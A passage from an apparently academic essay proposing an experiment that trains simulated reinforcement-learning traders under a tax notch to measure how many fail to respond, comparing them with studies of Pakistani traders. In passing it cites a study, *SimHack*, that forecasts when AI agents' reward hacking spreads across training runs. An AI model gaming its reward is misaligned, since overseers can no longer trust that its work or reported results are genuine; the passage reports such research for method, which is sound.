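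The human figures do not carry over. A multiplier of 3.3 corrects for the barriers that a particular group of Pakistani traders faced, and an elasticity of 0.1 partly reflects how they felt about work. The time people took to adjust also does not predict how many updates an agent will need.

People's mistakes may not carry over either. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that language models reproduce textbook solutions to well-known games but make errors unlike people's in unfamiliar ones. If so, a model might handle a standard tax notch well but fail at an unusual one. Teo has not tested his hypothesis, and the evidence he collects is mixed. One study he cites found that models varied less than people do. In another, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people, although the textbook solution is never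 to cooperate.

### An experiment with a known best answer

Researchers could directly measure the share of agents that don't respond to a notch by training simulated traders whose preferences they set. The reward would be take-home pay minus a cost of effort, using Kleven and Waseem's formula with an elasticity of 0.1. At the 300,000-rupee notch, every agent that would otherwise earn up to about 26,700 rupees above the cutoff should then lower its earnings to the cutoff.

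1. Train each agent under a flat tax of 5 per cent until its income settles. Vary the agents' skill so that they settle 2,000, 7,000, 20,000 or 35,000 rupees above the future cutoff. The last group should stay above it, which checks that the method does not count a sensible choice as a friction.
2. Introduce the notch and continue training. For every agent, train a twin with the same random seed that stays under the flat tax. The twins show where the agents would have been without the notch, so the researchers do not have to fit a curve through the gap.
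3. Give some agents no information about the tax, some the two rates and the cutoff, and some the take-home pay at every income. The agents would need earlier practice with other schedules to make use of this information.
4. Save each policy at the moment the notch appears and after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 further updates. Run each saved policy 100 times without any learning, and divide the number of runs in the dominated region by the number for its twin.

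The policy saved when the notch appears has never trained on it, so it shows how an agent responds to a step it first meets in use. For the two groups that start beyond the dominated region, the researchers would compare the agents' incomes with the optimal income given by the formula.

With 20 seeds for each combination, the design needs 480 training runs. One or two seeds would not be enough, because repeated runs of the same set-up can differ widely. *SimHack* used five real runs to predict when hacking would reach half of all attempts in other runs of the same set-up, and the average error was still 23.5 per cent. That study used 325 runs of language models and about 9,000 hours of processor time, but simulated traders would take much less processor time to train.

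For agents that know nothing about the tax, how far from the cutoff they start should matter a lot. Suppose an agent starts at 307,000 rupees and its attempts have a standard deviation of 1,000. The higher tax rate makes it work slightly less, and it settles at about 306,200. Fewer than one attempt in a billion reaches the cutoff, so the agent stays there and keeps about 283,200 rupees, although it could keep 285,000 by working less. An agent that starts at 302,000 crosses the cutoff often and soon moves down. Among Pakistani traders, by contrast, the unresponsive share was almost the same in the lower half of the dominated region as in the whole region.

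The researchers should report every seed separately. An unresponsive share of 40 per cent could mean that about 40 of every policy's 100 runs stayed in the dominated region, which would resemble a population with individual frictions. It could also mean that 12 policies each left 2 runs there and the other 8 each left 97, which would be evidence of shared discovery.

In a version with a reward bar, the agents would start below a threshold at which the tax falls. The researchers would first use the formula to find which agents would gain enough from crossing the threshold to justify the extra effort. They would count an agent as unresponsive only if it belonged to this group and stayed below the threshold.

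If the results held for single traders, researchers could move to an economy in which many agents learn at once. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes one candidate, TaxAI, in which households see their own savings and productivity, along with group averages, and learn to behave under income, wealth and consumption taxes. Researchers would have to add a notch to its income tax. They would also no longer know each household's best choice, because it would depend on what the other households had learned.
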